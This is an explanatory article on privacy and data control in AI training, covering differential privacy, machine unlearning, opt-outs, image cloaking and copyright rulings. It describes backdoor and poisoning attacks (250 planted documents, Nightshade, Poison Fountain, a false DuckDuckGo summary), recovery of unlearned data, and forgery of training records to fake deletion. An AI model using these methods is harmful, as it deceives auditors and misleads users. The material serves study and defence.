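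Google acknowledges this in its announcement, saying that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Google adds that protecting each user would be better where a developer can tell which data belong to whom, but nobody has that information for web text.

The same arithmetic limits the protection that differential privacy guarantees against poisoning. The guarantee caps the influence of one planted sequence, but for the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the gibberish experiment, it would weaken to an ε of at least 500.

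### Alice's divorce

Protecting each person's data would still leave a problem, which *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with three friends. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce.

If a developer treats everything Alice wrote as one unit, the guarantee compares the model with one trained without her messages. That other model would still have trained on Bob's question and his message to Charlie, so both models could reveal the divorce and the definition would still be satisfied. The developer could make the unit larger and protect each whole conversation Alice took part in, but Bob's conversation with Charlie would remain in the training data because Alice isn't in it.

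Alice wants the secret itself protected wherever it appears. Brown and colleagues call this "secret-level" differential privacy and point out that someone would have to find every passage that gives the secret away. Bob's question about custody reveals the divorce without mentioning it, and a later remark that Alice is single might reveal it too. Differential privacy is attractive largely because nobody has to decide which text is sensitive, and secret-level privacy would lose that advantage.

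A fact can stay secret no matter how many people know it, so it isn't always fine for protection to weaken as a fact spreads. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publishing. The journalists' emails would have repeated the same names in different words, and the names were as sensitive at the end of the year as at the beginning. Removing duplicates wouldn't have helped much, since the emails weren't copies of one another.

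None of this is an error in the mathematics. Differential privacy works as intended when a secret stays within one unit, such as a person's search history or a row in a medical table. Brown and colleagues accept that training with it is better for users than training without it, but they object to describing the result as "privacy-preserving" to people whose secrets also appear in other people's text.

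They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public, and then perhaps adapt a model on a user's private data for that user alone. They add that publicly accessible text was not always meant for everyone to read, and that it is hard to tell which text was. The author of the race report and the runner may disagree, for instance, so the rule has to specify whose intention counts. Most of the web has no record of what anyone intended.

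### Contextual integrity

Brown and colleagues base their view of privacy on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. To describe a flow of information, you have to specify who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender passes it on. A patient who tells a doctor about chest pains during a check-up is sharing sensitive information, but doing so fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the flow breaks those norms, even though the information and the patient are the same.

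The theory explains what goes wrong in Alice's case better than differential privacy does. Alice told Bob as a friend, so a chatbot that tells a stranger changes both who receives the information and the terms on which it was shared. The formula for differential privacy accounts for neither. The theory also fits the race report, because other club members reading about the runner's collapse is different from an insurance company asking a chatbot about the runner's health.

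Several research groups have therefore tried to build contextual integrity into language models or tests of them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine such studies and argued that most of them use the theory's vocabulary without applying the theory. In their view, eight of the nine used a different idea of privacy. Some treated it as keeping "sensitive" data from leaking, and others as sharing no more than a task requires. Three equated it with obeying rules such as the American health privacy law HIPAA. But an act can be legal and still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train.

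They also object that the studies tend to use "context" for a single task, such as booking a trip, while in Nissenbaum's theory it means a whole area of social life, such as medicine or education, with its own roles, purposes and values. A flow of information that breaks existing norms isn't automatically wrong. For example, a new way of sharing medical records might break a hospital's norms and still be good for patients. A full analysis would cover who gains and who loses from the flow, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

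Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't consider the earlier studies worthless, and a rough check on what an AI agent shares may well prevent some harm. But if they are right about what contextual integrity requires, the theory can't supply the rule that differential privacy lacks. Google's software could clip every sequence's gradient without any information about who wrote the sequence or for whom. Applying contextual integrity requires that information, and then a judgement about competing interests, for each of the billions of passages in the dataset.

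## Removing data after a model has been trained on them

Differential privacy helps only if a developer builds it into training from the start. For existing models, the simplest rule is to delete data on request. The image dataset LAION-5B is a good test of that rule because nobody disputed that part of it had to be deleted.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* puts the number at 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION, the non-profit that created the dataset, had tried to filter out such links before releasing it. It withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December,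 along with the older LAION-400M.

LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves, so withdrawing the datasets did not remove any images from the web. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford team and its partners also reported the original links to law enforcement.

A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed in August 2024. Two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Stanford supplied more. LAION (2024) compared them with hashes of its own dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against the poisoning that Carlini and colleagues had described. It found 2,236 matches, about one link in 2.6 million, without anyone having to open an image. More than half of those links were probably dead already. A list of hashes only covers images that someone has reported, so the new dataset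 is free of known abuse images but may still contain others.

LAION also took down every accessible copy it knew of and urged everyone else to delete or clean theirs. Publishing the 2,236 links would have given anyone a directory of abuse images, so Re-LAION-5B leaves out tens of millions of other links as well. People with an old copy can remove everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal. But this is voluntary, and LAION can't check whether they do it.

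None of this changed the models already trained on LAION-5B. Thiel asked for "tainted models" to be withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. That stopped new downloads from that page, but people who already had the model could keep using it.

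### Why deleting a file leaves the model unchanged

A trained model runs without its training data, so erasing a page from the dataset changes none of the model's parameters. Saving the update that each example caused and subtracting it later also fails, because every update depends on the ones before it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The first example is 10, which moves the parameter to 5, and the second is 4, which moves it to 4.5. If the developer then tries to remove the first example by subtracting its update of +5, the result is −0.5. Training on the second example alone would have given 2.

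Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts unlearning as successful if the possible models, and their probabilities, are the same as if the data had never been used. Differential privacy would meet this standard only with an ε of 0, and then the model couldn't learn anything.

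### Exact unlearning with shards

Retraining from scratch without the deleted data meets the definition, but it is very expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called SISA, which limits in advance how far the influence of each example can spread:

1. The developer divides the examples at random into shards, say 20, with each example in only one.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing.
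3. To classify a new picture, all 20 models vote.
4. To delete an example, the developer removes it and retrains only the model for its shard.

One deletion then takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly when a developer collects requests and handles them together. With *S* shards and *K* random requests, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup>)

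If 50 deletion requests fall at random across 20 shards and are handled together, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>), or about 18. Handling the requests one at a time would take more computation, because 50 retrainings of one shard add up to two and a half full trainings. Bourtoule and colleagues find that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three requests per shard.

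The developer can also divide each shard into slices and add them to training one at a time, saving the parameters each time. Retraining then restarts from the last save made before the deleted example was added. For a single request, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. It did much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, where it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of pictures with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had too few examples of each category to learn from.

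In another test, which used ten shards, starting from a model trained on public data nearly closed this gap. But this approach doesn't help someone whose page is in the public data, as the running club's race report would be.

Sharding also looks difficult for language models. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence from Google that people ask to delete roughly one item in a million. At that rate, a developer would receive about 9,700 requests for the 9.7 billion documents left after filtering for Olmo 3. To keep below three requests per shard, a developer handling them in one batch would need more than 3,200 shards, each with about three million documents and its own model.

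A developer who can predict which people are likely to ask for their data to be removed could group that data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the model less fair if those people belong to groups it already treats badly. FlexOlmo's removable modules also depend on keeping data separate.

Separate training has to be used from the start, so it can't help with an existing model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, also point out that developers first have to find the data. If the runner who collapsed asks for deletion, the developer has to decide whether to remove only the race report or also a forum post that mentions "the guy who went down at mile ten". Retraining removes the influence of only the items that have been identified for deletion.

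### Approximate unlearning

Most methods for language models adjust the existing parameters instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training update for the data to forget:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> + η*g*

Here *g* is the gradient for those data, so the update raises the loss on them and makes the model worse at predicting them. Taken too far, this ruins the model, so developers usually add a second term that penalizes high loss on a sample of other data.

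In a common test, TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors, then try to make it forget some of those authors. They compare its answers with those of a model that never trained on the facts to be forgotten. The comparison gives a *p*-value, which is small when the two sets of answers clearly differ. A method passes if *p* is above 0.1.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report results for seven unlearning methods on three models. Only their own method, UNLEARN, passed the forgetting test. Gradient ascent failed it even though it reduced the models' score on other tasks to zero, probably because a ruined model doesn't resemble a properly retrained one.

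They then asked about the same facts in other languages. After UNLEARN removed facts in English, one model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bad translation is an unlikely explanation, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations. A failure means that the model's answers still differ measurably from those of a model that never learned the facts. It doesn't prove that a stranger could extract the facts, but a developer who tested only in English would have wrongly declared success.

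### Forgotten postcodes at the bottom of the list

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the facts can remain. The researchers invented 400 people with Canadian postcodes, insurance numbers, blood types and years of birth, trained a model to memorise these details, and then tried to make it forget some of them.

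After training with a version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the letter or digit that the model gave the lowest probability at each step.

The trick works because unlearning moved the correct characters so far down the model's ranking that they came last. A model that had never seen a postcode would not consistently rank the correct letter last, or in any other particular position.

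The 97% figure is the best result, for one kind of detail and one method, although the researchers saw similar effects with others. The attack also requires the model's probabilities, which are available to anyone with an open-weight model but not to most users of a closed chatbot. Storing the parameters less precisely recovered little here, although it had brought back supposedly removed facts in earlier research, so an auditor who tried only that method would have been falsely reassured.

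Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found a similar problem in image classifiers that had to forget a whole category of pictures. These are some of their results:

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten category | Pictures that a membership test flags | Internal similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Retrained without the category | 0% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
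| SCRUB (an unlearning method) | 0% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac (an unlearning method) | 0% | 4.2% | 0.087 |

The last column shows how closely each model's internal representations of the forgotten pictures match those of a retrained model, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Both methods eliminated correct answers on those pictures, but they also made the model's representations less like the retrained model's than they were before.

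Amnesiac's score of 4.2% on the membership test is suspiciously low, because the model that never saw the category scored 26.3%. Researchers usually treat a lower score as better, but one this low may show that someone tried to hide something. Internal differences don't by themselves show that anyone can recover the pictures, though Yong and colleagues found that models often relearned the forgotten category after a little further training on it.

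Language models have the same weakness. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used a simple linear formula to read information about forgotten data that remained in the models' internal signals. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content can return after fine-tuning on harmless data, which it attributes to similar sentence structure in the two sets of text. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore accidentally restore someone's deleted details. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than several older ones, but not as well as retraining the model without the data.

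### Proving that a developer deleted the data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can never tell from a model's final parameters alone whether data have been removed, because different data can produce the same model.

Each training update uses the average gradient of a batch. If two examples have gradients of 3 and 5 for some parameter, the average is 4. Two other examples with gradients of 2 and 6 have the same average, so they produce the same update. Suppose a developer replaces every batch that contained the race report with one that has nearly the same average gradient. The developer now has a plausible training record that ends with the same parameters but doesn't include the report.

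Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist under fairly realistic assumptions, and call the replacement forging. If unlearning only means having parameters that could have come from the remaining data, the developer can claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues compare the problem to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from several friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

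It is much harder to forge a record that a careful auditor would accept. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated training steps to measure how much the results vary because computers can round sums differently from one run to the next. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor who recomputed the steps would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that an example picked at random is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute, so a forger would have to construct one deliberately.

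These are good reasons to think an auditor can catch today's forgeries, but only with the training record. Someone who has only the finished model can't recompute anything, so the original argument still applies. The records can also be huge. VaultGemma is a small model, but saving its parameters after each of its 100,000 updates would take about 200 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors should check the process of unlearning rather than its result. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents such proofs for unlearning and adds defences against two known kinds of forging.

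### Removing data and preventing an output

Even with a perfect proof that data were deleted, a model might still be able to produce the information in them. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes the data's influence out of the model, from suppression, which stops certain outputs. Developers often call both "unlearning".

A model can produce something it never trained on. If a developer deletes every page with a certain phone number, the model can still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. It might also infer someone's health problem from data about similar people and details in the user's prompt. The problem is much worse with image generators. Fortune reports that before the LAION-5B discovery, researchers thought unchecked models made abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photos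 of children. A model trained only on Re-LAION-5B might still do that.

Suppression may leave the information in the parameters, and it can require the developer to keep the data. A filter can't block every answer about the runner's collapse without some record of who the runner is and what to block.

The choice between removal and a filter depends on the complaint. If the author of the race report objects to the use of the text, removing it addresses the objection even if the model can still describe the race. If the runner wants to keep strangers from learning about the heart problem, a filter might work, but deleting one page might not.

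### Erasure rights in Europe

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as some uses in the public interest. Researchers often assume that this right covers trained models as well as datasets, but Bogen and colleagues say this is unsettled. They consider it extreme to delete a whole model because one person asks.

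In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on models trained on unlawfully processed data. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), regulators can impose fines or order the erasure of some or all of the dataset, or of the model itself. They must consider whether the measure is proportionate, including whether retraining is possible. A summary by another law firm, CMS, titled *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists retraining as a measure regulators might order.

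However, A&O Shearman explains that the earlier violation should not make later use of the model unlawful if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and that its later use involves no personal data. A model's legal position can therefore depend on how much it has memorised. CNIL, the French regulator, notes that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise personal data.

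CNIL is also unusually specific about what it will accept. In CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, the regulator acknowledges that erasing data from a model raises "unprecedented difficulties" and allows developers to take disproportionate cost and complexity into account. PPC Land summarises the main options:

- Developers can retrain periodically, so that one run covers many requests, and then give users the updated model. They can also require users by contract to run only regularly updated versions.
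- If retraining would be disproportionate, developers must use robust filters or similar measures on the output. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of names.

CNIL also expects developers of generative models to check for memorised personal data by querying the model with selected requests. This is a reasonable minimum, but the model in the postcode experiment would probably have passed such a check.

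CNIL accepts filters that suppress data when removing the data would cost too much. There is a precedent in search engines. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain results from users in the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

Deadlines make full retraining even less practical. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days.

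### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission has required several companies to delete entire models. In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models that the company had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, backed by legal penalties, rather than through a technical test. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

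Bogen and colleagues call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It avoids the problems of approximate unlearning because no model remains to test. But it also discards everything the model learned from lawful data, which is a much greater loss for a general language model than for a photo app's face recognition.

Deleting a model or its training data doesn't remove copies that others hold. When the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition in 2023, it required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. A company can do this when it knows who has its data, but the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it.

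## Opt-outs, altered images and lawsuits as means of control

Removing data from a trained model is so difficult that many data owners would rather keep it out from the start. They want developers to use their data only as they permit, but a program can follow their wishes only if they state them in a form it can read. On the web, this is usually a small text file called robots.txt, which the engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, when some crawlers were overloading websites.

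### How robots.txt works

A crawler that follows the convention requests this file before it downloads anything else from a site. If the running club wanted to keep its race reports from OpenAI, the file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, and the slash after "Disallow" bars it from the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name. These crawlers have to stay out of the members' pages but may copy the rest, so a new developer's crawler could copy the race report because the club's webmaster had never heard of that crawler.

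Nothing forces a crawler to obey robots.txt, since the server sends its pages to any program that requests them. The Internet Engineering Task Force wrote in its 2022 formal standard that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". The publisher Ziff Davis argued in court that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical lock by ignoring robots.txt. A federal judge in New York disagreed and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

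Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file would apply only to future visits to one website. Common Crawl's archives keep the pages its crawler collected before the site blocked it, and a newspaper that quoted the race report has its own robots.txt. The club's webmaster controls the club's file, so neither the author nor the runner who collapsed can use it to block crawlers.

A site's robots.txt file names the crawlers it wants to block, but it can't separate the different uses a crawler's pages are put to. Common Crawl's crawler gathers pages for linguists and spam researchers as well as AI developers, so a site that blocks it withholds its pages from all of them. Google lets sites refuse training for its Gemini models under a separate name, Google-Extended, but the AI summaries in its search results relied on the same crawler as ordinary search. When Google introduced the summaries,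 a site that wanted to stay out of them also had to give up the text previews under its normal results.

### Permission and payment since 2024

The most thorough study of these permissions is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied three widely used training datasets. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* that, within a single year, robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a public Google dataset, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service put 45% of C4 off limits, and these terms often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

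C4 came from an April 2019 Common Crawl archive, so anyone with a copy could keep training on text that was restricted later. The new restrictions affected only people collecting fresh data.

Newer standards are meant to distinguish between uses that robots.txt treats alike. The Internet Engineering Task Force began drafting a vocabulary for AI preferences in 2025. In September of that year, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, introduced labels that let a site accept search indexing but refuse training, or refuse the use of its pages in AI answers. Another standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets a site set a price or other terms for the use of its content. These standards let owners make more precise requests, but crawlers can ignore them as easily as they can ignore robots.txt.

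Payment systems can enforce more, because a company like Cloudflare sits between the crawler and the website and can withhold the page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new sites and tested a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and an error code meaning "payment required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare sends the page and bills the crawler's operator. This works only if Cloudflare can recognise the crawler.

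In August 2025, Cloudflare described a test of whether the AI search company Perplexity obeyed robots.txt. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had listed, barred all crawlers from them in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers, and Cloudflare traced some of the requests to a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when it reached robots.txt. Perplexity disputed that those requests were its own and argued that fetching a page for a user who has asked about it isn't crawling.

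TollBit, which charges crawlers on publishers' behalf, reported that 13% of AI crawlers' requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. The figure could be too high or too low, because TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem and can't count crawlers that pass for people.

European law gives an opt-out more force. Developers may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved that right, for example in machine-readable form. Developers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to follow robots.txt, but Meta declined to sign.

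### Pictures altered to mislead a model

Artists who can't keep crawlers away can try to make the images crawlers collect less useful. Glaze, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023, protects an artist's style from people who fine-tune an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. It relies on how image models process a picture as a list of numbers, called features, which can change a lot even when the picture looks almost the same.

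Suppose an artist paints in charcoal. Glaze first makes a temporary copy, *x*<sub>T</sub>, of the picture *x* in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then searches for a change δ to the original's pixels that makes this distance small:

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*x*<sub>T</sub>)‖²

Φ computes the features, and a limit on δ keeps the change hard to see. A person still sees a charcoal drawing, but the model learns to associate the artist with Van Gogh's style. The Chicago team asked more than 1,000 artists to judge the results. By the artists' ratings, Glaze disrupted imitation over 92% of the time, and over 85% when the imitator tried countermeasures.

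Nightshade, a later tool from the same team, attacks the model itself. It alters pictures of dogs so that their features resemble those of cats, and a generator that trains on enough of them starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the output for one prompt in a leading image generator of the time. As in the 250-document experiment, the rest of the dataset does little to dilute the attack, because few of its pictures relate to any one prompt.

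The tools' own makers obtained both results under laboratory conditions. There appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model.

In 2024, Hönig and colleagues showed that this protection can be removed. They added a little random noise to protected pictures and ran them through ordinary software for enlarging images. The software removed the noise along with much of the protection, so the researchers could imitate the artists again. They defeated every protection tool they tested, including Glaze.

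LightShed, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented in 2025, goes further by learning what the protection looks like. Nightshade is free to download, so the researchers could make as many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures as they liked. They trained a network to reconstruct the added pattern from the protected picture alone. A strong reconstructed pattern shows that the picture is protected, and subtracting it cleans the picture. LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and also worked on Glaze and other tools it had not trained on.

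An artist can update Glaze but not the pictures that people have already copied. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this argument in 2021 about similar tools against face recognition. The artist has to choose a defence today that will hold against every future method of getting around it, while the developer can store the picture and wait for a better method. Glaze still hinders a casual imitator who doesn't know about these methods, which may be what many artists need, but it's a poor defence against a developer with a large engineering team.

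### Feeding bad text to crawlers

Some opponents of AI want to do more than protect their own work. In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) reports that the links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. A member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

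Beyond copyright, they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and they think regulation has come too late because the technology has already spread around the world. Other supporters object more narrowly that developers took people's work without asking and ignored polite refusals.

Poison Fountain has probably had little effect on leading models so far, although nobody outside the developers can measure it. The group wants to make models worse in general, and in experiments by Halder and colleagues, that kind of damage grew with the share of corrupted data. Buggy code from some websites would be a tiny share of tens of trillions of tokens, and the web already contains plenty of accidental bugs. Landymore notes that nobody knows how many sites will adopt the links or how easily developers can filter out the code. The small share would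 be much less reassuring if someone used the same method to plant a backdoor.

The Reddit group r/poison, which also started in January 2026, has had a more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group had 46,000 followers by August and that its members once got the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One of their posts claimed that JD Vance had infected Trump by biting him and had himself died at the age of 205.

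This is very little evidence about trained models. A search engine typically writes such a summary by finding current pages, putting their text into the model's prompt and asking for a short answer, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Very few serious web pages discuss whether the president has rabies, so a few joking posts can dominate the search results. The false answer also appears to have gone away, and an error is much easier to remove when it comes from a few retrieved pages than when it comes from the parameters.

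Search summaries are therefore easier to poison, but poisoning them does little for the campaigners' aims. It barely harms the developer and misleads people who happen to search that day. The rabies story was too silly to fool many people, but the same method would work for a false drug dose or a rumour about a private person. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If Poison Fountain did affect a model, programmers whose software failed would probably be the first to notice.

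Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group, which it called r/poisonai, because the posts are clearly satire. A human reader would agree. The media researcher Robbie Ford also told AdNews that companies use similar methods to get their brands into AI answers and call it marketing.

Website owners can waste a crawler's time without spreading falsehoods. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, released in 2025, leads crawlers that ignore a site's crawling rules into a maze of machine-written pages about real scientific facts. Crawlers that follow those rules never reach these pages.

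### Proving that a model used a work

Authors can do little to enforce permissions if they can't tell when someone breaks them. Developers rarely publish their datasets, so authors can usually examine only the finished model. Long passages extracted from a model are strong evidence that it was trained on a text, as the experiments with novels showed, but models memorise most texts far too weakly for anyone to extract such passages.

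Membership inference is an alternative that tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. A typical test measures how well the model predicts the text and treats unusually low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran several such tests on Pythia models, whose training data are public. The tests did barely better than guessing in most settings, because one text among billions has little effect on the model.

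Earlier studies of membership inference had reported much better results, partly because they compared old texts in the training data with newer ones outside it. A test can separate these two groups by date and topic without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Hayes and colleagues (2025) improved membership inference by training many comparison models, but the results were still modest, and few authors could afford to train that many models.

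A court would also need to know how often the test wrongly implicates a developer. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can work this out for an ordinary text, because it would require versions of the same model trained without that text. A chatbot might predict the race report easily because its model trained on the report, on a newspaper's summary of it, or on thousands of similar reports.

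They suggest that authors plan ahead. Before publishing, the author writes *N* equally plausible versions of an odd sentence, picks one at random and hides it on the page. Later, the author ranks all the versions by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the page, the published version is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so the chance of its reaching rank *r* or better is:

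*p* = *r*/*N*

If a model ranks 1,000 versions of a sentence, the published version would come first by luck once in 1,000 times. The test works only if the model remembers the sentence. Meeus and colleagues (2024) inserted such sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and could not detect medium-length ones even after repeating them 100 times. Removing duplicates from the training data would also make the method less effective. The method does not help with pages that are already online.

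Differential privacy makes proof harder still, because it also limits what an author with a legitimate grievance can infer.

Courts can order a developer to open its records, but in the lawsuits against Meta this has been slow. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing about which magazines Meta had trained on. Meta had listed nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to name everyone who approved downloading certain pirated collections that contained a plaintiff's works. Meta must also explain how it got nine terabytes of such data that it deleted in July 2023.

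### Three rulings on acquisition, training and memorisation

In three lawsuits that reached a ruling in 2025, courts took different approaches to the question of permission. The two American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *GEMA v. OpenAI* |
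|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | San Francisco, June 2025 | San Francisco, June 2025 | Munich, November 2025 |
| Acquisition | Scanning purchased books is fair use; keeping a library of pirated ones isn't | Not judged separately from training | Preparing a dataset can count as text and data mining |
| Training | Fair use | Fair use on the evidence these authors offered | The mining exception doesn't cover works that the model memorises |
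| Memorisation | No claim that users received copies | Too little text recovered to matter | Text stored in the parameters is a copy |
| Latest status | Settlement approved, July 2026 | Claims about file sharing continue | Appeal pending in spring 2026 |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called training Claude on the authors' books "exceedingly transformative" (summary quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). But Anthropic had also kept more than seven million pirated books in what Alsup called a central library, including books it had decided not to train on. He thought pirating books that are on sale was "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the copies were immediately used for training. He didn't base the decision on that view, because Anthropic had kept the books for other purposes too (excerpt in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, *Judge Alsup grants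 partial summary judgment to Anthropic*).

Two days later in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and did not assess them separately, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). Meta won largely because the 13 authors had no evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. In a passage quoted in Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025), Chhabria wrote that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful and that these authors "made the wrong arguments". He thought the better argument was that a model could flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors.

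Memorisation barely affected either American case. The authors suing Anthropic didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing text, and nobody got more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books out of Meta's models. The Meta figure fits the extraction results for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. A lawsuit over a heavily memorised book such as *Harry Potter* could be very different on this point.

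In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held that both the lyrics in the model and those in its answers were copies under copyright law. The exception for text and data mining covered copying works to prepare a dataset, but not memorising them. So a developer that collected every song lawfully could still infringe copyright if its model memorised the lyrics.

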